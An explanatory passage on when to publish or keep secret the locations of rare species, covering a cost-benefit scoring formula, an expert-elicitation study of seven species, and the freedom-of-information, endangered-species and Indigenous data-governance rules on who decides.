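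*B* is the expected benefit to conservation, and *C* is the expected cost if the information stays as secret as planned. *C*ₚ is the cost if everything is public, and *p* is the chance that everything becomes public anyway. The last part of the formula is the extra cost of a leak multiplied by its probability. For full publication, *C* equals *C*ₚ, so the score is the benefit minus the cost. The option with the highest score is best for the species, as long as more resources for conservation always make extinction less likely.

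Suppose a botanist finds a rare orchid, and full publicity would do 150 units of harm. This number and the others in the table are invented.

| Option | Benefit | Cost without a leak | Chance of a leak | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 100 | 150 | Already public | 100 − 150 = −50 |
| Publish the name and a vague location | 60 | 30 | 0.3 | 60 − 30 − 0.3 × 120 = −6 |
| Keep it secret | 10 | 5 | 0.2 | 10 − 5 − 0.2 × 145 = −24 |

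All three scores are negative, so the botanist's best choice is the least harmful option, partial publicity. Suppose AI makes it much easier to find the orchid from its photograph and vague location, raising the chance of a leak under partial publicity to 0.7. Its score then falls to −54, and secrecy becomes the better choice. Secrecy is better whenever that chance is above 0.45, the point at which both options score −24.

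AI could also make the location harder to keep secret, for example if a collector's classifier recognised the orchid in a hiker's photograph. If the chance of a leak under secrecy rose from 0.2 to 0.4, secrecy would score −53, slightly worse than publishing everything. When a location is likely to get out whatever the botanist does, keeping it secret sacrifices most of the benefits and may not prevent the harm.

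That last result depends on two simplifications in the formula that make secrecy look worse than it may be. The formula treats a leak to one collector as if the whole world had found out, and it assumes a leaked secret brings none of the funding or public support that open publication might. It also leaves out that the botanist can publish later but can't undo publication, which is a good reason to wait when the scores are close.

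Reducing the harm from publicity can matter more than preventing leaks. If a fence and a warden cut the harm from full publicity from 150 to 60, and the leak chances are 0.3 and 0.2 as before, publishing everything scores 40, partial publicity 21 and secrecy −6. This is why Stuart advises arranging protection first. People working on the night parrot similarly released more information as protection came into force.

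Ryan and colleagues also tried the method on real decisions. They asked people who knew about particular discoveries to put a monetary value on the costs and benefits of full publicity, partial publicity and secrecy. Eight replied, and seven gave usable numbers. Each gave a lowest, highest and most likely value, and said how confident they were that the true value lay in that range. The researchers turned the answers into probability curves and drew 1,000 sets of values from them for each species. The table shows which option was most often best and which was most often worst.

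| Species | Most often best | Share of runs | Most often worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wollemi pine | Partial publicity | 82% | Secrecy |
| Smooth newt | Full publicity | 61% | Partial publicity |
| Giant ibis | Full publicity | 60% | Secrecy |
| Alpine tree-frog | Partial publicity | 55% | Secrecy |
| Tiger | Partial publicity | 50% | Secrecy |
| Red handfish | Partial publicity | 50% | Secrecy |
| Unnamed species | Partial publicity | 46% | Partial publicity |

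Partial publicity was most often the best option for five of the seven species, and secrecy was not most often the best option for any of them. Some of these results are much more certain than others.

The case against secrecy is firmest for the Wollemi pine. Using only the most likely values, partial publicity would score 40 in the informant's own units, and full publicity would score −35. Partial publicity would still score 5 even if the exact location were certain to leak, while secrecy would score 2.5 at most. Unlike with the invented orchid, no increase in the risk of a leak would make secrecy the better choice.

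The result for the unnamed species means very little. The informant for that species put the most likely cost at 2.5 billion under all three options, while the benefits were around a million, so random variation in the costs determined the outcome of almost every run. This explains how partial publicity could rank best more often than the other options and also rank worst more often.

The smooth newt's result reverses if we use the informant's most likely values. Full publicity would then have a benefit of 50,000 and a cost of 800,000, while secrecy would have a benefit of 800,000 and a cost of 100,000, so secrecy would be better whatever the chance of a leak. The simulation favoured publicity because the informant was only 20 percent confident that publicity's benefit was between zero and 1 million. The fitted curve couldn't go below zero, so it put the remaining 80 percent above 1 million.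 Ryan and colleagues describe their curves as illustrative, and this one seems to have determined the result.

The choice of cases may also have favoured partial publicity. All the projects had withheld something and most had already released some information, and people who had chosen partial publicity might think well of it. None of them said they had used a structured method to decide. All of them named funding as a benefit, and they expected benefits more often for agencies and conservation groups than for the species itself. Poaching was the drawback they mentioned most. The study records what a few experienced people expected, and nobody has yet compared such expectations with the outcomes.

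Partial publicity can also be worse than either full publicity or secrecy. This was true for a species that tourists want to see in one of the study's simulated examples. A vague announcement attracts visitors, who are expensive to manage, without bringing the full benefits of publicity. For a simulated species with a high price on the illegal market, secrecy was best.

That last example also shows why it matters who knows the secret. If only the government knows, the score is 940,100. Telling local community groups too raises the benefit from 1 million to 1.5 million, but also the chance of a leak from 1 to 10 percent. The preprint's results table lists a score of 691,000 for this option, but the score calculated from its inputs is 991,000, which would make telling the groups slightly better than keeping the secret within government.

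### Who may decide?

The person who finds a species can't always choose whether to keep the record secret, because once a public body holds it, someone can ask for it under freedom-of-information law.

Most European countries belong to the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. Article 4 allows an authority to refuse a request if disclosure would harm the environment the information describes, such as the breeding sites of rare species. The authority must interpret this exception narrowly and consider the public interest in disclosure. If it can separate out the sensitive part, it must release the rest. An agency could therefore withhold the coordinates of an eagle's nest, but it would struggle to justify withholding a whole wind farm report just because the report contains the nest's location.

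A US law lets the government withhold the specific locations of endangered, rare or commercially valuable species in national parks. Officials can still release a location if they decide that doing so would serve the park's purposes without creating an unreasonable risk of harm or theft.

Under the Endangered Species Act, the government normally publishes maps of "critical habitat", the areas a threatened species needs, and federal agencies then have to avoid destroying or damaging them. Regulations allow the government to decline to designate critical habitat if the map would make poaching or other human threats worse. The species then goes without that protection, so officials have to weigh the danger from collectors against the danger from construction.

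Wolf collars cause disputes because several groups have reason to want the data. A rancher may want to know when a pack is close to the cattle, and someone who hates wolves could use the same information to kill them. Washington State's public-records law exempts radio frequencies and locations from telemetry studies. The state wildlife department may still give them to other government agencies, universities, tribal governments and the owner of the land concerned. This tiered access means a rancher could learn about wolves on the ranch without the data being open to anyone who files a records request.

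Indigenous peoples may have a claim to decide whether data are published that doesn't depend on what is best for the species. Many know a great deal about the animals and plants in remote places where scientists have few records. Gallagher and colleagues argue that anyone who combines this knowledge with ecological data must respect the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). Authority to control means the community has a say in who may use its data and for what.

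A decision score can't settle who has the authority to decide whether a location is published. A community might refuse to publish the location of an animal that lives at a sacred site, even if the score favoured publication. It might also want a location made public to help stop a mine, when scientists would rather keep it secret. Some respondents to Ryan and colleagues' questionnaire gave respect for local Indigenous peoples' wishes as a reason for not disclosing a discovery, so these wishes already affect decisions.

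Government rules have been slow to include Indigenous communities in these decisions. The Australian Department of the Environment's policy on sensitive ecological data covers data the department owns, holds or manages, but leaves Indigenous matters and culturally significant sites to possible future versions. Staff could follow the policy without asking the people on whose land a species was recorded. Researchers can avoid this by agreeing with the community, before fieldwork starts, on who will hold the exact records and who can approve their release.
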